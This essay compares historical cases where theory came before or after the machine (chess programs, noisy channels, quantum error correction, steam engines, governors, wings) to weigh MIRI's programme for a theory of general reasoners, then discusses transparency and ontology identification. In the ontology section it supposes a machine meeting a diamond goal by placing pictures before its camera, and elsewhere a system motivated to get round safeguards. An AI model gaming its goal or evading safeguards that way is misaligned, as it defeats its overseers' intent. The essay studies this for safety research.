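Shannon recognized that his machine would not learn from its mistakes. He considered a program that adjusted its own weights according to the games it won, but did not think the methods known in 1950 were practical. Learning has since become practical. In 2017 DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to evaluate positions by playing against itself, and in 2020 the developers of Stockfish, one of the strongest chess programs, added a neural network that had learned to evaluate positions from examples. They later removed what remained of the handwritten formula. Stockfish still searches a tree of moves and applies minimax. Shannon's theory explains that part of the program, but not why the network's weights produce good evaluations.

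Shannon's theory does define a correct evaluation of a chess position. For positions with up to seven pieces, computers have worked backwards from every possible ending and stored the answers, so anyone can look up such a position and find out if an engine has misjudged it. In Soares and Fallenstein's terms, Shannon had worked out what problem a chess program should solve. For the learned half of a particular program, explaining why it solves that problem well is still largely a matter of testing. Shannon could state the problem fully in 1950 because the rules of chess define winning, a large advantage that people trying to specify good behaviour in the world don't have.

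### Rockets and noisy channels

Theory can also be useful long before the machine exists by setting a limit that holds for every design. In 1903 Konstantin Tsiolkovsky published an equation for the speed a rocket gains in empty space. If the rocket throws out exhaust at speed v and its mass falls from m_0 to m_1, it gains a speed of v · ln(m_0/m_1). To gain 9 kilometres a second, roughly what a launch into orbit requires, with exhaust at 3 kilometres a second, a rocket must start out e^3 or about 20 times as heavy as it ends up, so 95% of its starting mass is fuel. With exhaust at 4.5 kilometres a second, the ratio falls to about 7. Tsiolkovsky used such figures to recommend liquid hydrogen and oxygen, and rockets in stages, decades before Sputnik reached orbit in 1957. The equation ignores gravity and air, and nobody could derive from it how to keep a large engine from shaking itself apart.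 Engineers on the Saturn V tested for that by setting off small bombs inside running engines to see if the burning would become steady again. Tsiolkovsky also started with Newton's mechanics, which was over two hundred years old. MIRI's researchers think the equivalent basic laws for general reasoners are still missing.

Shannon's *A Mathematical Theory of Communication* (1948) set a limit for communication, and here he had to invent the basic concepts as well. Imagine a line that carries bits and flips each one, independently, with probability p. Engineers call this the binary symmetric channel. Its capacity, the largest share of the transmitted bits that can carry the message if the message is to arrive reliably, is

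C = 1 − H(p), where H(p) = −p · log₂ p − (1 − p) · log₂(1 − p).

H(p) measures how uncertain the receiver is about each flip. For p = 0.11, the two terms are about 0.35 and 0.15, so H(p) and C are both about 0.5.

Counting shows where the formula comes from. In a block of 1,000 bits, the line will flip about 110, and there are roughly 2^500 likely patterns of flips, so each message can arrive as any of about 2^500 blocks. There are 2^1000 possible blocks. If no two messages are likely to arrive as the same block, there is room for about 2^1000 / 2^500 = 2^500 messages, so each block can carry about 500 bits of information.

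Shannon proved that at any rate below a noisy line's capacity, codes exist that make the chance of error as small as anyone likes. For a line that flips 11% of bits, the capacity is about half a message bit per transmitted bit. Before Shannon, the obvious protection against noise was repetition. If the sender transmits each bit three times on this line and the receiver takes a majority vote, the chance of error falls to about 3.4%, and with five copies it falls to 1.1%. Pushing the error towards zero by repetition slows the message towards a standstill, which Shannon showed is unnecessary.

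His proof showed that such a code exists without producing one. He imagined choosing the transmitted blocks at random and showed that the average choice works well, so at least one choice must. But a receiver with a random code would have to compare what arrived with each of some 2^500 possible blocks. For decades engineers looked for codes with enough structure to decode and enough disorder to perform well. Robert Gallager found a good family around 1960, but the computers of the time were too slow for it, and most people forgot about it. In 1993 Claude Berrou, Alain Glavieux and Punya Thitimajshima presented turbo codes, in which two simple decoders pass their guesses back and forth until they agree. On a channel with a different kind of noise, these came within 0.7 decibels of Shannon's limit, so the sender needed about 17% more power than the theoretical minimum. The inventors had developed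 them largely by experiment, and some specialists did not believe the figures until they had reproduced them. In 2009, 61 years after Shannon's proof, Erdal Arıkan published the first codes with both an efficient decoder and a proof that they reach the capacity of channels like this one.

Shannon assumed that the engineer knows the statistics of the noise, that they do not change, and that the receiver can wait for a block of any length. Noise on real telephone lines comes in bursts, and phone calls tolerate little delay, so engineers had to measure their channels and adapt the codes. Throughout, they knew how far each code was from the best possible one. MIRI wants a theory of general reasoners to be useful in this way. The history also shows that people can understand a correct idea long before they can use it fully. Telephone companies could use mediocre codes in the meantime without causing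 a catastrophe.

### Quantum error correction

Quantum error correction is the closest parallel to MIRI's proposal, because people worked out the theory of how to make a quantum computer reliable before they had one. A quantum computer stores information in qubits, each of which can be in state 0, state 1 or a weighted combination of the two. In the mid-1990s laboratories could barely operate a single quantum logic gate, and some physicists thought that noise would make larger machines impossible. Nobody can copy an unknown quantum state, so a sender cannot transmit it three times. Measuring a qubit to check it for errors forces it into 0 or 1 and destroys the combination.

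In 1995 Peter Shor found a way round both difficulties. His code spreads the state of one logical qubit, which holds the information, over nine physical qubits. The computer then measures only comparisons among the nine, such as whether two neighbours agree. These show where an error has occurred without revealing the stored state. The measurements also make small errors correctable, because they force a qubit that has drifted slightly either back to its original state or into a complete flip, which the computer can undo.

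Correction requires extra qubits and operations, which introduce errors of their own. Within a few years of Shor's paper, several groups proved that correction can still remove more errors than it adds. Suppose a simple code fails only if two of its components fail together, and 100 pairs of components could cause this. If each component fails with probability p, the encoded version fails with probability of about 100p². For p = 0.001, that is 0.0001. Encoding the encoded qubits again gives 0.000001, and a third level gives 10^(−10). But for p = 0.02, the first level gives 0.04, and every further level increases the probability of failure. The threshold in this example is p = 0.01. The threshold theorem shows that realistic machines also have a threshold, below which engineers can make the error as small as they like by adding qubits.

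Shor's own code has a rather low threshold, as *Quantum computing at the quantum advantage threshold* (2022) explains, and many groups moved to the surface code, in which qubits on a flat grid interact only with their neighbours. The size of such a code is its distance d, an odd number. A code of distance 7 can correct any three errors, so it takes at least four, or (d + 1)/2, to defeat it. That is where the exponent in the scaling law comes from:

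logical error rate ∝ (p/p_th)^((d+1)/2).

Here p is the error rate of the physical components and p_th is the threshold. Each time the distance grows by two, the logical error rate falls by a factor of p_th/p, which physicists call Λ. If Λ is less than 1, larger codes have higher logical error rates.

So engineers had a precise test for a machine that did not exist, and they took almost thirty years to pass it convincingly. *Quantum error correction below the surface code threshold* (Google Quantum AI and collaborators, 2024) compared surface codes of distance 3, 5 and 7 on a superconducting chip and measured Λ = 2.14. The largest code used 101 physical qubits, had an error rate of 0.143% per correction cycle and kept its state 2.4 times as long as the best single qubit on the chip.

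The experiment followed the law closely enough to confirm its main prediction, but it also revealed several effects that the law leaves out. Qubits sometimes leaked into states other than 0 and 1, and removing this leakage in every cycle raised Λ by 35% on a similar chip. When the researchers added errors on purpose, the exponent was only about 80% of (d + 1)/2, probably because errors on different qubits were correlated. With a simpler code that protects against one type of error at a time, they reached distance 29, but the error rate stopped falling at about one error in 10^10 cycles. About once an hour, a burst of errors hit some 30 neighbouring qubits at once, and the researchers did not know why. On earlier chips, high-energy events had caused worse bursts every ten seconds or so, until a change in component design stopped most of them.

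Google had demonstrated a working quantum memory, not a full computer. The distance-7 experiment performed no operations on the stored information, and a classical computer worked out the corrections afterwards, according to *Real-Time Quantum Error Correction System Stack* (2026). *Surface code scaling on heavy-hex superconducting quantum processors* (2025) gives the range of Λ values reported by October 2025 as 1.56 to 2.15. An experiment with up to 448 neutral atoms, described in *Architectural mechanisms of a universal fault-tolerant quantum computer* (2025), also produced a factor of 2.14, but the match with Google's figure is a coincidence. The atomic figure compares only two code sizes over four rounds and uses information about which atoms had gone missing, as *Quantum Technologies* (2026) explains.

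*Quantum error correction well below the color code threshold* (Lavasani, Reed and colleagues, 2026) reports the newest result, which is much stronger. The experiment used trapped barium ions at the company Quantinuum and a related family of codes. Error rates per cycle were about 5.5 × 10^(−4) at distance 3, 3.8 × 10^(−5) at distance 5 and 5 × 10^(−6) at distance 7, which gives a Λ of about 12. The distance-7 figure rests on three failures in 29,000 runs. In random sequences of gates on pairs of encoded qubits, moving from distance 3 to distance 5 cut the error per gate roughly ninefold, though with a wide margin of uncertainty. The corrections again came after the runs.

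A larger Λ reduces the number of physical qubits needed for each logical qubit. Suppose an application needs a logical error rate of 10^(−10) and the scaling law holds down to that rate. At Google's rate of improvement, a logical qubit would need distance 51 and about 5,200 physical qubits. At Quantinuum's rate, it would need distance 17 and about 430 physical qubits. The hourly bursts on Google's chip give reason to doubt that the law holds that far on every device.

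Leakage was a problem for Quantinuum too, and pumping stray ions back into the right states cut the logical error fourfold at distance 3 and eightfold at distance 5. The record of detected errors also helped the team find and fix a fault in how the software tracked the qubits. *Entangled logical qubits on a superconducting quantum processor* (2026) reports that theory and simulation put the average component of an IBM chip below the threshold, but a few bad qubits limited the improvement until the researchers found ways to avoid them. *Demonstration of Logical Error Suppression in a Surface Code Memory* (2026) reports that the logical error fell as the distance increased in selected regions of the same chip.

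This is an impressive precedent for MIRI's purposes, with two reservations. First, physicists could state exactly what they wanted, which was to get back the quantum state they had put in, while a theory of general reasoners would need a specification that nobody has yet written. Second, the errors come from stray fields, heat and faulty controls, not from an adversary looking for weaknesses in the code, while a theory of general reasoners might have to cover a system with a reason to get round the safeguards.

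For convenience, the early theorists mostly treated natural errors as random events with fixed probabilities. But a badly calibrated control turns a qubit slightly too far in the same direction every time, and such errors can build up much faster. If each of 100 steps has a 1 in 10,000 chance of flipping a qubit at random, the total chance is about 1%. If each step is instead a rotation that would by itself give a 1 in 10,000 chance, and all the rotations add up, the total is about 71%. Simulations had suggested that the surface code has a threshold for these errors too, but nobody had proved it for a fixed amount of rotation, according to *Proof of a positive coherent-error threshold for topological quantum codes* (Tamiya and Koashi, 2026). They published a proof in September 2026, two years after Google's experiment. It assumes that the comparisons between qubits are free of error, which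 no device has yet achieved.

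## When did the machine come first, and what separates the two kinds of case?

Engineers have often built a machine decades before anyone could explain it. Yann LeCun, then Facebook's director of AI research, made this point in December 2017 in reply to the machine learning researcher Ali Rahimi. Rahimi had told a large AI conference that the field had become alchemy, full of tricks that worked but that hardly anyone understood. Synced (2017) reported that LeCun called the comparison insulting and wrong. His written reply listed machines that came before their theories: the telescope before optics, the steam engine before thermodynamics, the aeroplane before aerodynamics, radio before information theory and the computer before computer science.

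He also explained this order by saying that theorists, left to themselves, study simple phenomena and take up a complicated one only when it matters in practice. He thought that insisting on theory could do harm, and blamed this insistence for the neglect of neural networks in earlier decades. If he is right, MIRI was asking researchers to work against the usual order of discovery.

### Steam engines and Carnot's limit

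In Thomas Newcomen's engine of 1712, steam filled a cylinder, a spray of cold water condensed it, and air pressure pushed the piston down. The engine turned only about 0.5% of the fuel's energy into useful work, but that was good enough for a coal mine, where fuel was cheap. While repairing a model of it, James Watt found that most of the steam went into reheating the cylinder after each spray. In 1769 he patented a separate condensing chamber, which cut coal use by more than half, although he had no theory of how efficient an engine could be.

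Sadi Carnot, a French military engineer, supplied one in 1824. He considered an ideal engine that can also run backwards, using work to move heat from a cold place to a hot one. Suppose it takes 100 joules of heat from a boiler, turns 20 into work and passes 80 to the condenser. Run backwards with 20 joules of work, it takes 80 joules from the condenser and returns 100 to the boiler. Suppose somebody then invents a better engine that gets 25 joules of work from the same 100. It could drive the ideal engine backwards and have 5 joules left over, and the boiler would lose no heat overall. The pair would produce work forever by cooling the condenser. Physicists now treat the impossibility of such a device as a law of nature, so no engine, whatever its design or working fluid, can get more work from the same heat than a reversible one running between the same two temperatures.

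In modern terms, the highest possible efficiency is

1 − T_cold / T_hot,

with temperatures measured from absolute zero. For a boiler at 100°C and a condenser at 30°C, that is 1 − 303/373, or about 19%. Raising the boiler to 200°C raises the limit to about 36%. Engineers in Cornwall had already found that high-pressure steam saved coal, and Carnot's theory explained that it did so because it was hotter. Carnot thought of heat as a fluid that an engine does not use up. This was wrong, and Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson had to repair the theory around 1850.

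Quanta Magazine (2021) calls thermodynamics perhaps the best illustration of a fundamental idea that emerged from long practical experiment. Once the theory existed, inventors could base their designs on it. In 1893 Rudolf Diesel published a design for an engine based on Carnot's ideal cycle. The cycle required impractical pressures, so he had to give it up, but he kept the strong compression. His engine of 1897 turned about 26% of its fuel's energy into work.

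### Governors and Maxwell's condition

A governor keeps an engine at a steady speed. In the type Watt adapted for steam engines in 1788, two balls swing outwards as the shaft speeds up and partly close the steam valve. According to *Feedback Control*, a set of university lecture slides, England had more than 75,000 governors by 1868, when James Clerk Maxwell published the first theoretical study of them.

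In *On Governors*, Maxwell distinguished moderators from true governors. A moderator corrects the speed in proportion to the error, so an engine that loses part of its load settles at a slightly higher speed. A true governor keeps increasing its correction until the error is gone. The James Clerk Maxwell Foundation points out that Watt's device was only a moderator by this definition. In Maxwell's equations, a simple moderator always settles down, but a true governor may not. The engineer Fleeming Jenkin had built a governor with adjustable strength. As he made it correct the speed faster, it eventually began a "dancing motion" and jerked the main shaft.

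To explain this, Maxwell considered small disturbances, which are sums of terms of the form e^(st). For Jenkin's governor, s must satisfy a cubic equation,

s³ + as² + bs + c = 0,

in which a, b and c are positive numbers that depend on the machine's parts. One solution is always a negative real number, which describes a disturbance that dies away smoothly. The other two may be a complex pair, α ± iω, which describes an oscillation whose size changes as e^(αt). It dies away if α is negative and grows if α is positive. At the boundary α is zero, so s = iω. Putting this into the equation gives ω² = b and aω² = c, which can both hold only if ab = c. The governor is stable if ab is greater than c.

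When a = b = 2 and time is measured in seconds, setting c = 1 gives the solutions −1 and −0.5 ± 0.87i, so the oscillation halves in size about every 1.4 seconds. If c = 4, the solutions are −2 and ±1.41i, and the oscillation never dies away. If c = 15, they are −3 and 0.5 ± 2.18i, and the oscillation doubles in size about every 1.4 seconds. As c rises from 1 to 15, the real solution moves from −1 to −3, so the smooth part of the correction gets faster. Maxwell observed that inventors generally attended to this smooth part, because they had designed the governor to act that way, and overlooked the oscillation.

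In Maxwell's formula, friction in the governor's moving part raises ab relative to c. Without friction the condition can never hold, so an engineer who polished the bearings could make the governor worse. As a remedy, he recommended hanging a weight in a thick liquid to slow the movement.

Maxwell could not find a complete condition for equations above the third degree. One compound governor, which had already been built and used, led to an equation of the fifth degree. He found two necessary conditions for it but could not show that they were sufficient. *Routh–Hurwitz Criterion*, from the same lecture course, recounts that Edward Routh solved the general problem and won the Adams Prize in 1877, with Maxwell among the judges.

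### Wings before wing theory

When the Wright brothers flew in December 1903, the mathematics of airflow was well over a century old, but it had helped them little. In 1752 Jean d'Alembert had proved that a body moving steadily through an ideal frictionless fluid meets no resistance, whereas air does resist moving bodies. The Wrights instead built a small wind tunnel and tested as many as 200 model wings. Their earlier gliders' wings were about three times as long as they were wide. They made the next glider's wings about six times as long as wide, and it flew much better.

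Around the same time, Martin Kutta and Nikolai Joukowski worked out the lift on a wing of infinite length. Real wings have tips, where air curls round from the high pressure below to the low pressure above and leaves a whirl behind. Making the whirl takes energy, which the aircraft loses as drag. Frederick Lanchester described this in 1907, and Ludwig Prandtl published a theory that designers could calculate with in 1918 and 1919. For an ordinary flat wing, the smallest possible drag from this cause is

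C_D = C_L² / (πA),

where C_L and C_D measure lift and drag and A is the wing's span squared divided by its area. Doubling A halves this drag. Prandtl's theory explained what the Wrights had found by trial, and it also gave the best distribution of lift along the wing, which would have been very laborious to find in a wind tunnel.

### Project Hindsight and TRACES

Three famous cases can't show which order is more common. In the 1960s two American agencies tried to count. *Project Hindsight* (Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering, 1969) reports the Defense Department's attempt to find out whether its research budget had paid for itself. Teams of military scientists and engineers examined 20 weapons and other equipment, including the Polaris and Minuteman missiles, a torpedo, a transport aircraft and a night-vision scope. In each they looked for science or technology that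 its predecessor had lacked, then traced it back through documents and interviews. They recorded 710 "events", each a new idea together with the work that first tested it.

Sherwin and Isenson's *Project Hindsight*, a summary published in *Science* in 1967, reported that only 10% of these innovations existed when engineers designed the earlier system. A recognized defence need had motivated nearly 95% of the 710 events. The summary traced only 0.3%, or about two events, to undirected science, meaning research not aimed at a practical problem.

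The National Science Foundation, which funds a great deal of undirected research, commissioned its own study. *Technology in Retrospect and Critical Events in Science (TRACES)* (1968) traced the origins of five innovations: magnetic ferrites for computer memory, the video tape recorder, the contraceptive pill, the electron microscope and a chemical technique called matrix isolation. About 70% of the events it identified were research done with no application in mind, and such research peaked 20 to 30 years before the innovation.

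Much of the contradiction comes from the period each study covered. Hindsight counted only work done after 1945, although it found that some undirected research took 20 years or more to reach a weapon. TRACES went back as far as the 1850s but stopped counting at the moment of innovation. Hindsight kept counting while engineers developed the weapon, and about 60% of the events it counted for Minuteman II came after development had begun. Suppose a missile of 1960 has a radio. Hindsight would count a better transistor from 1955 and a new way of mounting it from 1961. TRACES would include Heinrich Hertz's discovery of radio waves in the 1880s and leave out the mounting.

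They also defined events differently. Hindsight looked for differences between a weapon and its predecessor, so it could never count Newton's mechanics, which both generations relied on. It also gave every event the same weight, so an advance as important as the transistor counted for no more than a minor improvement. The Office of the Director of Defense Research and Engineering accepted that it had not examined the role of basic science as a whole. Sherwin and Isenson thought that undirected science mostly reaches engineers decades later, as established general theory or through textbooks and handbooks.

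MIRI's research would probably have counted as directed under Hindsight's definition, which covers any deliberate search for new knowledge to solve a stated problem. The more worrying finding for MIRI is that results tended to reach weapons through personal contact between researchers and the engineers who needed those results. In 2013 nobody was designing the machine MIRI had in mind, so its researchers had no such engineers to talk to.

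Hindsight also shows that people can be wrong when they think they know enough to start building. Managers began at least three of the projects, including the Lance missile and the C-141 aircraft, after assurances that the necessary knowledge already existed. The record of events showed that it did not. Designers had extrapolated from earlier systems and been too optimistic.

### A well-defined task

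A clear task may be necessary for early theory, but it isn't enough to produce it. Chess, noisy telephone lines and quantum memories all gave theorists a clear task, but so did steam engines and governors, whose theory came after the machines. Mine owners in Cornwall compared steam engines by how many pounds of water they lifted one foot for each bushel of coal. A governor's task, to keep the speed constant, is even easier to state.

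Advocates and sceptics of MIRI's proposal agree that nobody has fully defined the task for a general reasoner, but they disagree about whether people can define it by thinking alone. Advocates can point to Kolmogorov and Shannon, who gave precise definitions to some ideas that had seemed too vague for mathematics. Someone who shares Karnofsky's doubts can reply that Kolmogorov could draw on centuries of experience with gambling and insurance, and Shannon on a century of telegraphy. In 2013 people had no comparable experience with general reasoners.

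### Known laws

Knowledge of the underlying laws better explains whether the theory or the machine came first, though not completely. Tsiolkovsky had Newton's mechanics and Shor had quantum mechanics, while Newcomen had no adequate theory of heat. But Newton's laws were a century old when Watt fitted his governor, and Maxwell's paper came another 80 years later. LeCun's account of what attracts theorists fits this case well. Physicists also had good equations for airflow by the 1840s, but could not solve them for a wing.

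Thomas Krendl Gilbert, an AI researcher quoted by VentureBeat, objected to LeCun's comparison, arguing that older engineering rested on natural science. He said that dam builders understand the forces on a dam of any size, but that large language models have no such theory behind them. Gilbert is right about modern dams, but early steam engines were also built without such a theory.

MIRI itself considered the basic laws of general reasoners missing, so a sceptic can conclude that people will have to build such systems first, as they did with steam engines. Advocates answer that the missing laws are mathematical, so researchers can look for them without a laboratory, as Turing did. Their answer works better for questions about proof and self-reference than for what a particular system will learn from its data, which nobody can derive from mathematics alone. In *Response to Yann LeCun*, Rahimi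 took a middle position, asking for simple experiments and simple theorems that people could build on. He thought mathematics for its own sake would not help.

### Limits that hold for every design

Carnot's limit applies to a car engine or a power station as much as to Newcomen's pump. Maxwell's cubic applies to a particular kind of governor, and an engineer with a different kind has to start again from that governor's equations. Limits that hold across designs can come before the machine, like Tsiolkovsky's, or after it, like Carnot's. Early work that finds such a limit does not go out of date when designs change. This matters for general reasoners because MIRI's researchers could not know which design would succeed.

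Advocates would rate their programme highly here, because Gödel's theorem and AIXI both provide limits that do not depend on a design. But nobody can measure how far a real system is from AIXI, as an engineer can compare a real engine with Carnot's limit by measuring heat and work. The scale for that distance also depends on an arbitrary choice of programming language. A sceptic would therefore give the programme credit for Gödel's limits on proof but very little for AIXI.

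### Failures that people can survive

Otto Lilienthal, the leading glider pilot of the 1890s, died in a crash in 1896, and the Wright brothers began with his tables of lift. In 1865 the boilers of the steamboat *Sultana* exploded on the Mississippi, killing more than a thousand people. These failures were terrible for the people involved, but others could learn from them and build better machines.

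The machines on MIRI's list, where theory came first, were no more dangerous than the machines that were built before their theory. A bad chess program loses games, and a poor code garbles messages. Theory came first mainly because people could not yet build the machine, or could not build one good enough to be useful. Newcomen could sell a steam engine that wasted over 99% of its fuel, but a quantum computer with the error rates of the 1990s was useless, so theorists had plenty of time. If crude general reasoners are useful enough to sell, this history suggests that companies will build them without waiting for a theory.

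To learn from failure, people also have to notice it. Windows on Theory's *Looking for car keys under the streetlight* (2018) compares cryptography before Claude Shannon, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman to alchemy. For centuries people relied on ingenuity to invent ciphers, and often didn't know that someone had broken them. In 1586 Mary, Queen of Scots, discussed a plot against Elizabeth I in cipher while Elizabeth's agents read her letters. Mary was executed the next year. Cryptographers later began to put the theory first. Diffie and Hellman published the idea of public-key encryption in 1976, before they had a practical way to do it.

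In at least one case, people insisted on calculating first because a single failure might have killed everyone. Before the first nuclear test in 1945, physicists at Los Alamos considered whether the explosion could start a fusion reaction that would spread through the atmosphere. They calculated that the burning air would lose energy faster than the reaction could supply it. They had a precise question and knew most of the relevant physics. Even so, calculations about nuclear weapons could go badly wrong. In 1954 the Castle Bravo bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the expected 6, because its designers had wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in it would contribute almost nothing.

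In 2013 Yudkowsky disagreed with Steinhardt and Amodei about whether dangerous reasoners would first make mistakes that people could notice and repair. This disagreement affects the case for early theory more than any of the others, but the usual precedents can't settle it because nearly all of them come from technologies whose failures people survived.

### What lists of precedents leave out

Both sides can also choose their examples. The computer is on MIRI's list because Turing's theory came before it, and on LeCun's because most of computer science came after it. Both are correct, because whether the theory or the machine came first depends on which theory someone pairs with which machine.

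Neither list includes early theories that misled people. Later writers used Newton's picture of air as separate particles to derive a rule that the force on a flat plate varies with the square of the sine of its angle to the wind. At 5 degrees, this rule gives less than a twentieth of the lift that a flat wing produces. Anyone who trusted it would have thought flight far harder than it is.

Counting events does not remove this problem, because Hindsight and TRACES both started with successful technology and worked backwards. Hindsight deliberately considered only research that somebody had used. *Enhancing Army Science and Technology* (Chait, Lyons and colleagues, 2007) drew on later studies of the same kind, which covered a tank, a helicopter and two missiles, all in service with the US Army.

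Suppose theorists work on 100 machines that do not yet exist, and only five of the theories help. A researcher who starts from the five successful machines will find early theory behind every one and never see the other 95. To estimate MIRI's chances, someone would have to start with all 100 attempts and see how each one turned out.

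## What would a theory of transparency have to provide?

Another way to judge MIRI's chances is to ask what the theory would have to contain and how much of it people have worked out since. This section starts with transparency, which Amodei called the linchpin of the 2013 debate.

### Readable parts and readable systems

In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser wrote for MIRI about the common view that logical rules are more transparent than neural networks. People usually write a logical system's rules by hand, and each rule has a fixed meaning, so an inspector can check whether any contradict each other. But neural networks and other opaque methods tended to predict better, so engineers often had to give up performance to get a readable system. On this view, anyone who wanted safe AI should put extra money into the readable methods and tools for making the others more readable.

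Muehlhauser had doubts about very large systems partly because an inspector can at least query a probabilistic network about how likely a statement is, while a large set of rules may offer no such query. Programmers can also write the same probabilistic model of the world in either form. He also wondered how much transparency comes from the user interface. A bad interface can be dangerous. In 1988 the American warship *Vincennes* shot down Iran Air Flight 655, partly because of an unclear display in its missile system.

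A theory of transparency has to state which questions an inspector can answer about a system, and how far to trust the answers. Classifying methods as clear or opaque isn't enough, because how readable a system is depends on the question and the inspector's tools. For example, anyone can read every line of a printed phone book and find a named person's number in seconds. But finding out whose number you have could take days, unless somebody sorts the same entries by number.

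### Finding diamond in a world model

Other parts of a program, as well as people, need to be able to read its world model. In MIRI's diamond example, the part that ranks futures has to find carbon atoms and bonds in the model without a person pointing them out.

This is easy if a programmer designs the model by hand. The AI Alignment Forum article *Ontology identification* describes a hypothetical model in which the number 6 stands for a carbon atom and is followed by a list of the atoms it is bound to. A carbon atom in a diamond is a 6 followed by exactly four 6s. In graphite, each carbon atom has only three carbon neighbours, so a program that looks for this pattern would correctly exclude it.

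The hypotheses in Solomonoff induction are opaque programs with no such labels. The best one might simulate a universe in which an intelligent civilisation makes the predictions, and the ranking program would have to look for the idea of diamond in the minds of that civilisation's members. Only the output has a known meaning, because it has to match the signal from the machine's camera. If a programmer told the machine to seek camera images of diamonds, the machine could satisfy that goal by putting pictures of diamonds in front of the camera.

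Soares and Fallenstein named this problem ontology identification. An ontology here is the set of things that a model or goal refers to, such as atoms, money or people. Given a goal stated in one ontology, the problem is to find the things it refers to in a world model that may use another. They also asked which kinds of world model would make this possible.

The handwritten model works only if its physics is right. Suppose the programmers know about atoms but not nuclei, and allow only hypotheses in which everything consists of indivisible atoms. Once the machine observes quantum effects, none of its hypotheses directly describes the real universe. The simplest one that fits its observations might be a universe of indivisible atoms containing an enormous computer that simulates quantum physics and controls the machine's camera. The machine would then try to make diamond in the imaginary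 universe around that computer, and it is not obvious what the machine would do in ours.

The common-sense solution is to redefine carbon as a nucleus with six protons, but *Ontology identification* offers no formula that would make a machine do this. Physics also can't settle the whole decision. Carbon-14 has six protons and forms the same bonds as ordinary carbon, but it has two extra neutrons, and the original goal doesn't specify whether it counts. The article compares this to deciding how much to care about chimpanzees, whose brains have some but not all of the features of human brains.

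The same problem could arise long before any new physics is discovered, as soon as the machine finds a more efficient way to represent diamond. As Soares points out in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, a real agent has to reason about an environment larger than itself, so it can't keep track of every atom. It would need a model with several levels, so that it could treat an aeroplane as having wings when reasoning about lift and as made of atoms when reasoning about corrosion. Its goal would have to keep the same meaning at every level.

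Programmers might restrict the hypotheses to a language of causes and categories, so that the machine could look for whatever causes pictures of diamonds. But the best hypothesis in that language could still be a simulation of some other program, with the diamonds hidden inside it. The programmers might instead have the machine ask them whenever its concepts change. But it would then have to find them in its new model, where the old definition of a programmer may no longer work either.

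### Translating a goal between two models

Soares and Fallenstein cited an earlier attempt at the problem, Peter de Blanc's *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems* (2011), which proposed a way to carry a goal over from an old model to a new one. The agent translates each state of the new model into a state of the old one, or into a mixture, such as half one old state and half another. It then gives the new state the value its translation has under the old goal.

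A good translation should let you use either model in place of the other. You can test this by translating a state from the new model into the old one, using the old model to predict the effect of an action, and translating the result back, which should give something close to the new model's prediction. The same should hold in the other direction, and the two models' predictions of what the agent would see should match. De Blanc added up the mismatches and had a computer search for the pair of translations with the smallest total.

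His example is an agent in a corridor that it believes has four places. It can step left or right, and it can see whether it is at the left end, at the right end or somewhere between. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five places. The best of ten searches matched each end of the new corridor with the same end of the old one, the new second place with the old second, and the new fourth with the old third. It matched the new middle place with a mixture of about half the old second place and half the old third. The translated goal gives a value of 1 to the right end and 0 everywhere else, as most people would expect.

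Suppose instead that the agent had wanted to stand in the second place from the left. The same translation gives a value of 1 to the second place in the longer corridor and about 0.5 to the middle. These values may be reasonable, but they come from a rule for matching predictions, not from anything the programmer said about the middle of a corridor.

De Blanc noted that translating a state into the other model and back nearly recovers it. This is true for the old corridor, where translating back and forth recovers the two inner places about 85% of the time. But it recovers the middle of the new corridor only 28% of the time, because the old model has nothing that corresponds to that place.

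The goal in De Blanc's example is also unusually easy to translate, because the agent can see the right end in both models. A diamond buried in rock gives the agent no such signal. De Blanc called his method ad hoc and said it would take too much computation for large models. It also requires someone to write out both models as tables of states, which a sealed program does not provide.

### Recovering a world model from behaviour

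Many AI systems have no separate component identifiable as the world model, so an inspector might wonder whether there is one to find. The term "world model" is also ambiguous. According to *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026), researchers use it for video generators and learned simulators as well as for models that predict the effects of actions.

*General agents contain world models* (Richens, Abel and colleagues, 2025) defines a world model narrowly, as the probability of each possible next state after each action in each state. The paper proves that anyone can recover approximately correct probabilities from the choices of a sufficiently capable agent, whatever the agent's design or training.

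Richens and colleagues point out that the good regulator theorem of 1970, which is reputed to show something similar, shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller acts deterministically. By that standard, a controller that takes the same action in every state would count as a model of its environment.

Their own theorem assumes an environment with finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and at least two actions. The probabilities never change, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, or a choice between sequences. For example, a cleaning robot might have to clean the kitchen, then the living room, and then return to its charger, or do the two rooms in the other order. The agent must be competent at every goal with up to n sub-goals, meaning that its chance of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible chance. If P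 is the true probability of some transition, the error in the recovered probability is then at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

Suppose an agent is at least half as successful as the best possible agent (δ = 0.5) on all goals with up to 101 sub-goals. For an event with a true probability of 50%, the recovered probability will be between 40% and 60%. If the agent does equally well on goals with up to 10,001 sub-goals, the range narrows to between 49% and 51%. So even an agent that often fails must have learned an accurate model if it does this well on goals with that many sub-goals.

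The bound is much weaker for rare events. With 101 sub-goals, an event with a true probability of 1% has an error bound of about 2 percentage points. The agent might behave as if the event could never happen and still satisfy the theorem's assumptions. This is a serious gap for safety, since rare events are often what an inspector most wants to know about.

The proof works by offering the agent bets. Suppose a robot will push a sticky door 100 times, and each push opens the door with some unknown probability. The robot must bet on whether the door will open at most r times or more than r times, and its action shows which it chose. "More than r" is the better bet when r is small, and "at most r" is better when r is large. If the door opens 70% of the time, an optimal robot switches at r = 70, so an observer can find the probability by varying r. A less competent robot may switch a little too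 early or too late, which makes the estimate less accurate. Repeating this for every state and action gives the whole model.

The agent needs a model only if it plans ahead. Richens and colleagues also proved that nobody can learn anything about the probabilities from an agent that only cares about the immediate result of its next action. Such an agent only needs to know that pushing the door works better than pulling it, so it acts the same whether pushing works 60% or 90% of the time.

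The experiments used agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, so the theorem guaranteed nothing about them. The method still recovered the probabilities with a low average error, which fell at about the rate the theorem predicts as the agents learned to handle longer goals. This suggests that the result doesn't require its assumptions to hold exactly, but the environment was tiny.

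Richens and colleagues hope people could use such methods to extract a model of a domain they do not understand, and then check an agent's plans against it. The guarantee would also become stronger as agents got better at long tasks, when mistakes in their goals become more dangerous. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the theorem to agents that see only part of their environment or act partly at random, and to less general agents.

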